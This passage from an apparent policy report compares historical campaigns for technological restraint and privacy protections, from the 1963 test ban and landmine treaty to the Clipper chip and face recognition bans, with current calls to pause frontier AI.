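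Both governments had their own reasons to want a ban. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers and particularly wanted to stop China from becoming one, while Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb. Those motives, together with the missile crisis, could explain the 1963 treaty without any marches. But Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling with persuading the president, rather than the arms controllers inside the government. He said this some years afterwards, but records from the time of Eisenhower's and Dulles's worries support his account. Public pressure probably made a test ban attractive to American presidents, and strategy and the missile crisis probably determined when they got one.

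### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Neither side would have to stop alone, as with the conditional pause that protesters asked of AI companies in 2026. The proposal spread quickly after Ronald Reagan took office, because members of his administration talked about fighting a nuclear war and peace groups could portray him as the "Mad Bomber", in Waging Nonviolence's phrase.

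The nuclear freeze movement was far larger than anything AI protesters have organised. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That autumn, ten states put the freeze to a referendum, and voters approved it in nine. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weakened one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate blocked the resolution, which would not have bound the president anyway. The campaign did not get the freeze it demanded. The United States went on building warheads and began deploying new missiles in Europe in November 1983.

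Historians disagree about whether the movement had a less direct effect. In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), Wittner argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiations and a softer tone. In April 1982 Reagan told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you", though later that year he claimed that foreign agents had helped to create the movement. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), concluded that citizens' activism had helped make American governments, including Reagan's, more willing to negotiate. Talks on long-range weapons opened at the end of June 1982, less than three weeks after the Central Park march, but Reagan had announced his proposal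 for them in May.

Sceptics have several other explanations for the treaties that followed. Some credit Reagan's military build-up with forcing the Soviet Union to bargain. Others point out that Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), traces Reagan's change of approach to autumn 1983, when he learned that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for a real attack. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, made concessions that his predecessors had refused. By the time he and Reagan signed the 1987 treaty abolishing their intermediate-range land-based missiles, the freeze movement had shrunk considerably.

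Wittner replies that Western activists and scientists influenced Gorbachev too. Laura Reed, who took part in the antinuclear work of those years, believes that activists created a climate in which the major reductions became possible. This claim is hard to test, and participants have reason to think well of their efforts. There is a good case that public pressure affected Reagan's language and his early return to negotiations, because the timing fits and his remarks show that he was thinking about public opinion. The case is much weaker for the 1987 treaty, which required a change of leader in Moscow.

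### Landmines and autonomous weapons

Anti-personnel landmines are cheap, and more than 50 countries had manufactured them by the 1990s. Estimates at the time were that they killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, many of them civilians in countries where the fighting had ended. Six humanitarian organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and the Red Cross, whose surgeons were treating the victims, joined the call for a ban.

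Governments first negotiated over anti-personnel landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In 1996 those talks produced new restrictions but no ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing states to negotiate outside the convention, and in December 1997, 122 of them signed a treaty that bans using, making, stockpiling or transferring the mines. Reed singles out the landmine ban as a case where humanitarian organisations and states worked as partners, instead of activists pressing governments from outside.

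The treaty's members gave up antipersonnel mines and have since destroyed more than 50 million of them. The United States, Russia and China never joined, though the United States hardly used such mines for three decades before sending some to Ukraine in 2024. The ban may have succeeded partly because most of the signatories were at peace and had little use for mines. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced their withdrawal because they feared a Russian attack.

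Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has tried to repeat the landmine success since 2013. It seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Support is broad, with 163 states backing a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026, and he called for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" as the convention's members met in Geneva that November (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

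Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states, a large majority of the 128 parties, support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes all 98 as supporters in its title. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war were enough.

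*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of talks. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the draft still committed states to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, it said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Delegates said the Russian negotiator claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, much as a leader in a two-level game cites opinion at home. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news reports agree that an expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

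After 13 years, the campaign has won a statement and a timetable for more talks. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a significant step forward, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes campaigners who saw it as two more years of delay. Some AI companies have said they will not supply fully autonomous weapons, but this does not stop a state that can buy them elsewhere or build its own.

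Both campaigns faced the same consensus rule, and a majority that wants rules on autonomous weapons could also leave the convention, as Løvold expects it will have to. But changing forums would not remove the differences between the weapons. Landmines had filled hospitals with amputees, whereas armies have so far used fully autonomous weapons in only a few instances. Military powers regard autonomy as a growing advantage, while many had come to see mines as dispensable. States can also count and destroy mines, but autonomy may be a software setting on a drone that a human could otherwise control, so an inspector would not necessarily know which mode the drone's owner would use in battle.

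### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge city council

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. The first objections came from biologists themselves. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after a colleague warned him about it. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the kinds of experiment the signers considered most dangerous. Researchers appear to have complied.

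The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Some of the scientists worried that politicians would step in if scientists did nothing, but there was no protest movement to satisfy. The field could restrain itself by agreement because it was small and most people in it depended on the same funders.

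Outsiders had more influence in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments in the second-highest risk class, and two of its biologists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed it. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, who had quarrelled with the university for years, held public hearings. In July 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended, on the riskier experiments. It also appointed a review board of local residents, none of them a molecular biologist. The board heard evidence from both sides for several months and reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council made those rules law the next month.

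The research was delayed for about seven months and then approved with a condition. The council had a strong position because the laboratory would be in its city and because Harvard's scientists were too divided to present the dispute as one between experts and the ignorant. Vellucci's grudge probably helped start the hearings, but it cannot explain why the board then approved the research.

The guidelines also slowed one competitor and favoured another in the race to make bacteria produce human insulin. A Harvard group under Walter Gilbert was competing with Californian teams. The guidelines required the highest level of containment for the group's method, and in 1978 it had to take its experiment to a government laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech, a new company, won the race using DNA that chemists had synthesised from scratch, which fell outside the guidelines' main concern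 and was treated more leniently. The insulin reached patients in 1982. Local regulation did not drive the industry out of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### Modified crops on two sides of the Atlantic

American farmers began planting genetically modified maize and soya on a large scale in 1996. In March of that year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. BSE was unrelated to genetic modification, but it led Europeans to distrust official assurances about food just as the first modified soya arrived. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to modified food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

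Greenpeace and other environmental groups led the campaign against genetically modified food, together with consumer groups, religious groups and farmers. Their protests were mostly small but attracted a lot of press. Supermarkets responded first. Between March 1998 and spring 1999, all the major British chains said they would remove genetically modified ingredients from their own products. Meanwhile, several national governments, some of which included Green parties, banned crops that the European Union had approved.

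The EU's approval procedure magnified this pressure. A new crop needed the support of a large majority of member governments, so a minority could block it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The EU approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004, when strict labelling and tracing rules were in force. On the four-grade scale this was a delay followed by a condition, but its effect on farming was close to a halt. Twenty years after the protests, European farmers grew modified crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States, although Europe still imported modified soya for animal feed.

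The same companies sold the same crops in the United States, which had a comparable scandal. In 2000 a coalition of campaigners had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a genetically modified maize that regulators had approved only for animals. Shops recalled hundreds of products and the developer withdrew StarLink, but no general moratorium followed. Federal agencies had decided years earlier to treat modified foods much like other foods, and no group of states could block their approvals. When Vermont began requiring labels on modified food in 2016, Congress replaced the state's law within weeks with a looser national one.

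Veto points explain only part of the outcome. European farmers stood to gain from keeping American crops out, and modified soya offered shoppers no obvious benefit to outweigh their fears. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, but by then approvals had resumed under the new rules. Europe could also act alone without fearing a military disadvantage, although it gave up some farm productivity.

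### Lives and products lost to restraint

Critics of these campaigns argue that the campaigns also had victims, though they are harder to identify than those of a bomb test. Their main example is Golden Rice, which scientists modified around 2000 to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. The scientists wanted to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing the rice had caused the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade in India alone. They held opposition to modified crops largely responsible.

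The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover replied in 2016 that the rice was not ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and a later one gave poor yields in field trials. If they are right, much of the estimated loss would have happened even without protests. Opposition has mattered more since then. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024 after farmers and environmental groups sued. The 1.4 million figure probably overstates the loss campaigners caused, but the objection behind it is sound, because the children who might have benefited had no say in how Europeans felt about their food.

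The restraint on recombinant DNA did much less harm. Nobody could be sure in 1974 that the experiments were safe, and biologists used the pause to breed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The authorities relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. The experiments have caused no known outbreak, and James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later called the whole episode a mistake. If a pause ends when the evidence improves, the delay lasts months, and there is less risk of losing a product altogether than with an open-ended pause.

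Restraint in atmospheric testing probably saved lives. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by American health agencies, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The military chiefs objected that a ban would end the country's superiority in weapons, but Eisenhower's scientific advisers thought it would preserve an American lead.

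A pause in frontier AI would face the Golden Rice objection on a larger scale, because people who are ill now might die waiting for treatments that better systems would have helped find. Supporters of a pause can answer that those treatments would still come later, while nobody could undo a loss of control over AI. The strength of that answer depends on how likely such a loss is and how much safer a pause would make the technology, and the historical cases can't settle either question.

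### Conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

| Case | Visible harm | Trigger event | Elite allies | Few producers | Easy verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Yes | 1954 fallout; 1962 missile crisis | Yes, including Kennedy | Yes | Yes | Halt; testing moved underground |
| Nuclear freeze | No | No single event | In the House, not the White House | Yes | Partly | Statement |
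| Landmines | Yes | No single event | Yes, led by Canada | No | Partly | Halt for members |
| Autonomous weapons | Little so far | None yet | Many states, but not the US or Russia | No | No | Statement |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Berg's planned experiment; Harvard's laboratory | Leading scientists; the mayor | Yes | Mostly | Delay, then condition |
| Modified crops, Europe | None shown | BSE, though unrelated | Several governments | Yes | Yes | Delay, then condition |
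| Modified crops, US | None shown | StarLink | Few | Yes | Yes | One product withdrawn; later, labels |
| Frontier AI | From some uses | Possibly, in 2026 | Some legislators | Yes | Partly | Open |

Having allies in office was the factor that best distinguished the more successful campaigns from the others. The campaigns that won a halt, a delay or a condition had allies with the authority to make the decision, while the freeze and the autonomous weapons campaign had majorities that someone else could overrule. Visible harm was not necessary, since neither recombinant DNA nor modified crops had shown any. Having few producers and a product that inspectors could easily test was not sufficient, since American campaigners against modified crops had both. The link between allies and success is partly circular, because a campaign succeeds largely by winning over the people who decide. The seven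 cases were also chosen with their outcomes already known, so the pattern might not hold in a larger sample.

AI clearly meets one of the five conditions, since only a handful of companies in two countries build the most capable systems. It partly meets three others. Some uses of AI have already hurt identifiable people, but the loss of control that campaigners fear most has not happened. The hacking reports of September 2026 triggered recruitment to PauseAI but have not yet triggered a halt. Compliance would be easier to verify than for autonomous weapons and harder than for atmospheric tests, because a large data centre is difficult to hide but outside observers cannot tell what its chips are doing. If a treaty limited only the largest training runs, developers might put more effort into efficient methods or into training across scattered sites, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests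 underground.

Of the conditions for success, AI campaigners most obviously lack allies in government. A few legislators support a pause, but neither Trump nor Xi has offered one. Landmine campaigners secured a treaty without the great powers, but a treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would bind almost none of its developers. Europe's rules on genetically modified crops suggest that outsiders could instead exert pressure by setting conditions on what companies may sell in a large market, though such conditions would not necessarily cover the training of systems that a company keeps for itself.

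The 1963 test ban is the closest precedent for a limit that two rivals accept together. The two sides signed it nine years after the Lucky Dragon incident, having come close to war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The treaty banned only tests that each side could detect without sending inspectors.

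## Historical cases: how privacy guarantees were won

The United States could verify compliance with the 1963 test ban using its own instruments, but citizens have no comparable way to check what their government does with their records. They have usually learned about new surveillance from a hearing, a lawsuit or a leak. Many of the guarantees campaigners now want from AI companies and governments date from the fights that followed.

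Six cases since the 1960s vary widely in how well they fit a pessimistic reading of those fights. In that reading, campaigners defeat a named programme, legislators write exceptions for security agencies, and the same capability returns by other means.

### The National Data Center and the Privacy Act

In 1965 a committee of American social scientists counted more than 600 major data sets in 20 federal agencies, stored on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers could hardly find out what data existed. The committee proposed a national data center that would preserve the files and open them to researchers. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, argued that the center's main value would be in linking records from different agencies. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) recounts how this plan for better statistics became a national controversy.

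Critics objected that linked records could become dossiers on individuals. Representative Cornelius Gallagher accepted that the planners did not intend this, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials added more files. At his hearings in July 1966, the planners could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Dunn had written after an earlier hearing that he didn't have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off". He later called his report's neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight".

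Newspapers attacked the plan and citizens wrote to Congress and the president. In 1967 the budget director agreed that the centre would hold only statistical summaries and samples. A House subcommittee recommended postponing the centre in 1968, and by 1970 the government had stopped planning it. Campaigners got the halt they wanted, but it gave citizens no rights over the files that agencies already kept. A Senate survey had found more than three billion records on individuals. In 1970 Gallagher complained that smaller data banks had appeared anyway, including an Army one on protest groups.

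Rules for existing files came from a committee that the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) set up in 1972. Its report the next year, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed what EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, a page by an American privacy group, calls its central contribution. The code has five principles:

1. Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
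2. People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the record-keeper uses it.
3. People must be able to stop a record-keeper from using information they gave for one purpose for another purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct or amend records about themselves.
5. Any organisation that keeps or uses personal records must make sure they are reliable and guard against misuse.

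The third principle is an early form of purpose limitation, the rule that nobody may reuse data for a new purpose without a new legal basis. Some businesses found the code acceptable. The computer manufacturer Control Data endorsed all five principles in a statement that Creative Computing (1976) reprinted.

Congress wrote much of the code into the Privacy Act of 1974, and *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* names the HEW report among the more significant influences on the Act. Watergate probably mattered at least as much to the timing, since Congress passed the Act a few months after Richard Nixon resigned. The Act binds federal agencies, not companies. According to Creative Computing's summary, an agency that asks for personal information must state its legal authority, whether answering is voluntary and how it will use the answers. People can inspect, copy and correct their records, and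 an agency needs their written consent to disclose a record unless an exception applies.

The Privacy Act of 1974 has wide exceptions. An agency may share records for a "routine use", which is any use it has announced and considers compatible with the purpose it collected them for. The CIA and law enforcement agencies can exempt their files from much of the Act. Enforcement is also weak. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* describes a bill that would have created a Privacy Commission to examine proposed data banks, but the final Act created only a temporary commission to study privacy.

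By the late 1970s agencies were comparing one another's files by computer to look for welfare fraud, and called this a "routine use". Congress set procedures for such matching in 1988 and specified that the law did not authorise a national data bank linking federal records on individuals. In March 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. The Department of Homeland Security then connected Social Security records to its system for checking immigration status, so that officials could check voters' citizenship in bulk. Opponents have challenged such transfers under the Privacy Act, with mixed results.

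Some of the record linking that survived the 1960s controversy did little harm. In its 1982 economic and agricultural censuses, the Census Bureau saved nearly $70 million by taking data on small businesses from administrative records instead of posting four million questionnaires. Kraus quotes a 1968 article by a Canadian economic official who thought the proposed centre only concentrated an existing privacy problem in one place. But concentration matters if the main danger is a future government with different intentions, which Gallagher feared.

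### The West German census boycott

West Germany planned a census for April 1983 that required residents to answer questions about their homes, work, education and income sources or pay a fine. The census law let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers, and let statistical offices pass individuals' data, with names removed, to other authorities. Hundreds of local groups called for a boycott, and citizens filed constitutional complaints. The country's highest court suspended the census two weeks before census day.

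The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) established a right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide, in principle, whether their personal data is disclosed and how it is used. The state may restrict this right only for an overriding public interest, under a clear statute and with procedural safeguards, and it may go no further than necessary. If the state compels people to hand over data that identifies them, the legislature must specify precisely what the data is for, and officials may not stockpile it for purposes they have not yet defined.

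The judges reasoned that computers now let officials combine scattered facts into a nearly complete profile of a person, so no personal data could be considered insignificant any longer. They also reasoned that people who expected the authorities to record their attendance at a demonstration might stay at home, which would harm democracy as well as the individual. Public pressure on any subject, including AI, depends on people being willing to attend demonstrations.

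The boycotters won a delay and legal limits on the use of census data, but they did not win everything. The court upheld most of the questions and accepted that strictly limiting the data to stated purposes would defeat the point of a census, because nobody can list all its future uses in advance. Instead, it required confidentiality and early anonymisation, and it struck down the provisions for using census data to correct registers and for passing individual data to other authorities. The government held the census in 1987 under a revised law, despite a second boycott.

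A boycott gave citizens unusual leverage here because the state needed their cooperation. The Federal Constitutional Court observed that people who distrust the authorities may not answer truthfully, which ruins the statistics. The judges also built on a 1969 decision about an earlier survey, so they might eventually have recognised the right without a boycott, though probably not in 1983.

Security agencies have repeatedly tested the right to informational self-determination. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched the records of millions of people for potential terrorists. In 2006 the court ruled that police may run such searches only when there is a concrete danger. In 2023 it found that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave police too much freedom to analyse pooled data by computer. Hesse rewrote its law and kept using software from the American company Palantir. Both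 rulings let police keep using these methods, but under tighter limits. The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) also found that the 2011 census, which used a new method that relied heavily on existing registers, was compatible with the right.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone scrambler that neither police nor criminals could practically break. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for American intelligence, hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who worked at AT&T's laboratories at the time, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

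The alternative, announced in April 1993, was the Clipper chip. It relied on key escrow, in which the government keeps copies of people's encryption keys. Two Clipper phones encrypted each call with a new session key. Each chip also had a permanent unit key, and the government split its copy of that key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. Before a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits) that let the other chip test whether the block was valid.

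An agent with a wiretap would record this block, decrypt it with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number. The two agencies would then supply their shares of that chip's unit key. Combined, these shares would decrypt the session key, which would decrypt the call.

To stop people from leaving the block out, each chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid one. In 1994 Blaze found a way around this. The block's 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so anyone could try made-up blocks until the chip accepted one, which took roughly that many attempts. The other phone would then accept the false block, even though it contained no usable key. The flaw let callers use the government's own strong cipher without giving the government a way to decrypt their calls, and it did not expose them to other eavesdroppers.

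The *New York Times* reported the discovery at the top of its front page, but Blaze believes Clipper would have failed anyway. A central store of keys would have attracted thieves, and the scheme required special hardware just as encryption was becoming almost free in software. AT&T's device cost over $1,000, and no other company produced a full product based on the scheme.

According to Discourse Magazine, campaigners gathered more than 50,000 signatures against the chip, and Apple, IBM and Microsoft also opposed it. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was industry's warning that key escrow would hold back American technology companies abroad, since foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. If that explanation is right, civil liberties groups won largely because their demand matched the interests of large exporters,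 an advantage that campaigners for an AI pause lack.

By 1996 Clipper had effectively failed, and by the end of the decade the government had also given up on its successors and relaxed its export controls on strong encryption. Americans kept the freedom to use encryption, though they gained no statute protecting it, and companies could now build it into ordinary products for the world market. This was a real gain, since the FBI had wanted to make Clipper-type encryption mandatory, as documents in EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* show.

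Police found other ways to get evidence. A 1994 law required telephone companies to keep their networks easy to tap. Investigators also learned to take messages from suspects' computers, where the messages are not encrypted. Blaze points out that police encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 American wiretaps in 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence. He considers the change an improvement, since encryption hinders mass interception much more than it hinders the investigation of a named suspect.

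### Total Information Awareness

After the September 2001 attacks, John Poindexter, a retired admiral, proposed a system to find terrorists by the traces they leave in everyday records. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired him to build it under the name Total Information Awareness (TIA). The system would search for suspicious patterns in visa applications, plane tickets, car rentals, credit card purchases, and medical and housing records, according to CBS News' *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*. Critics saw this as mass surveillance, the monitoring of a whole population instead of named suspects. One of Poindexter's own researchers acknowledged that the system would also lead to false accusations against many people.

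The programme was never secret, but few people noticed it until a series of newspaper articles in late 2002. Its director was easy to criticise because he had overseen secret arms sales to Iran in the 1980s. In July 2003 the press learned that his office was also planning a market in which analysts could bet on likely attacks. He resigned within weeks, and in September Congress cut off the programme's funding.

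The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, forbade any agency to spend money on TIA, its components or "any successor program". It exempted tools for "counterterrorism foreign intelligence", described in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy those tools only in military operations abroad or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. David Sobel, a lawyer at EPIC, said in IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead—Long Live TIA* that closing Poindexter's office would drive data mining "underground".

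He was largely right. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) used documents and intelligence sources to show that two of the most important parts had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters under the names Basketball and Topsail, often with the same contracts. The campaign had removed the programme from public view and also eliminated the parts designed to protect the public. Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006) reported that the new sponsor dropped a multimillion-dollar project to build privacy protections and abandoned audit trails that would have permanently recorded abuse by users.

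National Journal found no document linking the surviving tools to domestic eavesdropping, and by early 2006 Topsail was losing its funding. But Government Executive reports that the NSA had been running a separate secret programme under a presidential order since October 2001, and was collecting huge amounts of phone and internet data by mid-2002. When Congress closed the system the Pentagon had announced, this larger programme continued without congressional approval.

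### Snowden and the USA FREEDOM Act

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of classified documents. One was a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The records included the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. Section 215 of the 2001 PATRIOT Act let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the government had persuaded a secret court that everyone's call records were relevant.

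Two findings weakened the case for the programme. In January 2014 a federal oversight board could not identify any case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The section was also due to expire that June, so legislators who wanted to keep its other powers had to agree to new legislation.

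Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act and similar powers by requiring each request to name a specific term, such as a person, account or device. Phone companies kept the call records, and the NSA needed a secret court's approval to obtain those of a suspect's contacts and of the contacts' contacts. The Act also created a panel of outside lawyers who could argue before that court, and required the government to publish the court's important rulings or summaries of them.

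Even the narrower system, with 40 targets in 2017, produced more than 534 million call records that year, though that figure includes duplicates. In 2018 the NSA deleted its entire collection after finding that companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It shut the system down in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020. The oversight board calculated that the system had cost $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

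The Act barely changed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American companies turn over the messages of foreigners abroad to intelligence agencies. Those messages include many to and from Americans, and the FBI can search them for an American's name without a warrant. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

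Privacy-minded legislators had another chance when Section 702 came up for renewal in 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Republican rebels defeated two longer extensions in April and Congress settled for stopgaps. The law lapsed on 12 June, but collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the secret court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the statute lets collection continue until a certification expires.

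By November the intelligence chiefs were asking Congress to restore the law. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, objected to attaching the renewal to legislation that Congress could hardly refuse to pass. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took office. An expiry date gives campaigners temporary leverage, but in this case the agencies could still collect lawfully for several months.

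Agencies can also collect data in ways that neither reform stopped. The NSA ended a bulk programme for Americans' email records in 2011, but documents the *New York Times* obtained in 2015 showed it had found a substitute, partly by collecting data abroad, where looser rules applied. In a letter released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet use from data brokers without a warrant.

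### Face recognition

Police can use face recognition, a form of biometric identification, to compare a suspect's photograph with a database or to check every passer-by on camera. Opponents objected that the software made errors and that, even without errors, it would let police identify everyone at a demonstration. A federal study in 2019 found that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

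In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. By the end of 2021 about two dozen state and local governments had restricted it. Most of the bans covered only public bodies, though Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three companies limited their face recognition businesses within four days. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a national law governed the technology. Employees and civil rights groups had been demanding such limits for two years, so the protests probably affected when the companies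 acted more than what they decided.

Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. But the three companies were not the main suppliers to the police, who could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI. IBM's pledge also didn't prevent it from winning a contract in 2023 to build a biometric matching system for the British Home Office. IBM maintained that the contract was consistent with the pledge.

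Some governments soon loosened their limits on police use of face recognition or let them expire. In 2022, amid concern about rising violent crime, Virginia replaced a near-ban on local police use with rules permitting it, and New Orleans let its police use the technology to investigate violent crimes. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. The city bans in San Francisco, Boston and Portland stayed in place.

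Police have also gone around the rules. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked other forces to run at least five searches for them since the ban. None produced a match. The department admitted the requests broke the ordinance, but it faced no consequences from the city. New Orleans police received live alerts for about two years from a private network of cameras, although the city's rules did not allow that kind of tracking. The police chief paused the alerts in 2025, shortly before the *Post* exposed them.

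A city cannot bind federal agents. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that immigration officers had an app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people in the street from a phone photograph. According to a government document that 404 Media later obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. Congress has never passed the national law that Microsoft was waiting for, whereas the EU's AI Act restricts police use of live face recognition in public, with exceptions.

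Narrower rules have sometimes proved easier to keep. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face recognition match. His lawsuit ended in a 2024 court-enforceable settlement that forbids the city's police from arresting anyone based solely on a face recognition result.

### How well the pattern holds

| Case | What campaigners stopped | Room left for security agencies | What came back |
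|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Center | The centre, by 1970 | Exemptions in the Privacy Act | Record matching; wider pooling from 2025 |
| West German census | Transfers of individual answers | Police powers, subject to court review | Police data analysis on narrower terms |
| Clipper chip | Key escrow | Targeted wiretaps | Tappable networks; searches of devices |
| Total Information Awareness | The Pentagon programme | Classified annex | Research tools, without privacy safeguards |
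| Bulk phone records | Bulk collection, then its replacement | Section 702; collection abroad | No known equivalent for phone calls |
| Face recognition | Use by some cities and sales by some companies | Federal agencies | Repeals, borrowed searches, federal street scans |

If any later surveillance counts as a return, almost every case will fit the pattern, because computers have made every kind of record easier to collect. A stricter test is whether officials regained the same power over the same people without new legal limits. By this test, face recognition has returned in cities where federal agents now scan faces, and the pooling of federal records since 2025 comes close. TIA returned for research but, on the available evidence, not for use against Americans. The census transfers, key escrow and the phone records programme have not returned. The evidence is skewed, though, because a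 secret programme becomes known only if somebody exposes it.

Some of the difference seems to depend on how useful a power is to the agency that loses it. The NSA abandoned a phone records system that was expensive and produced almost nothing, while police and immigration officers find face recognition cheap and convenient. This suggests that guarantees against AI surveillance will come under more strain as the systems improve. TIA's early tools crashed when the NSA tried them on its own data, but current AI models can read and summarise such material on a large scale. That is partly why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over domestic surveillance in 2026.

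The form of the guarantee matters too. The German ruling restricted what any authority could do with personal data and let citizens enforce those limits in court, so police forces had to defend each new system there. The American ban on TIA was a condition on one year's defence budget, and the details of its exception were classified, so a citizen who suspected a breach had nothing to take to a judge.

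## Statistical studies and experiments on protest

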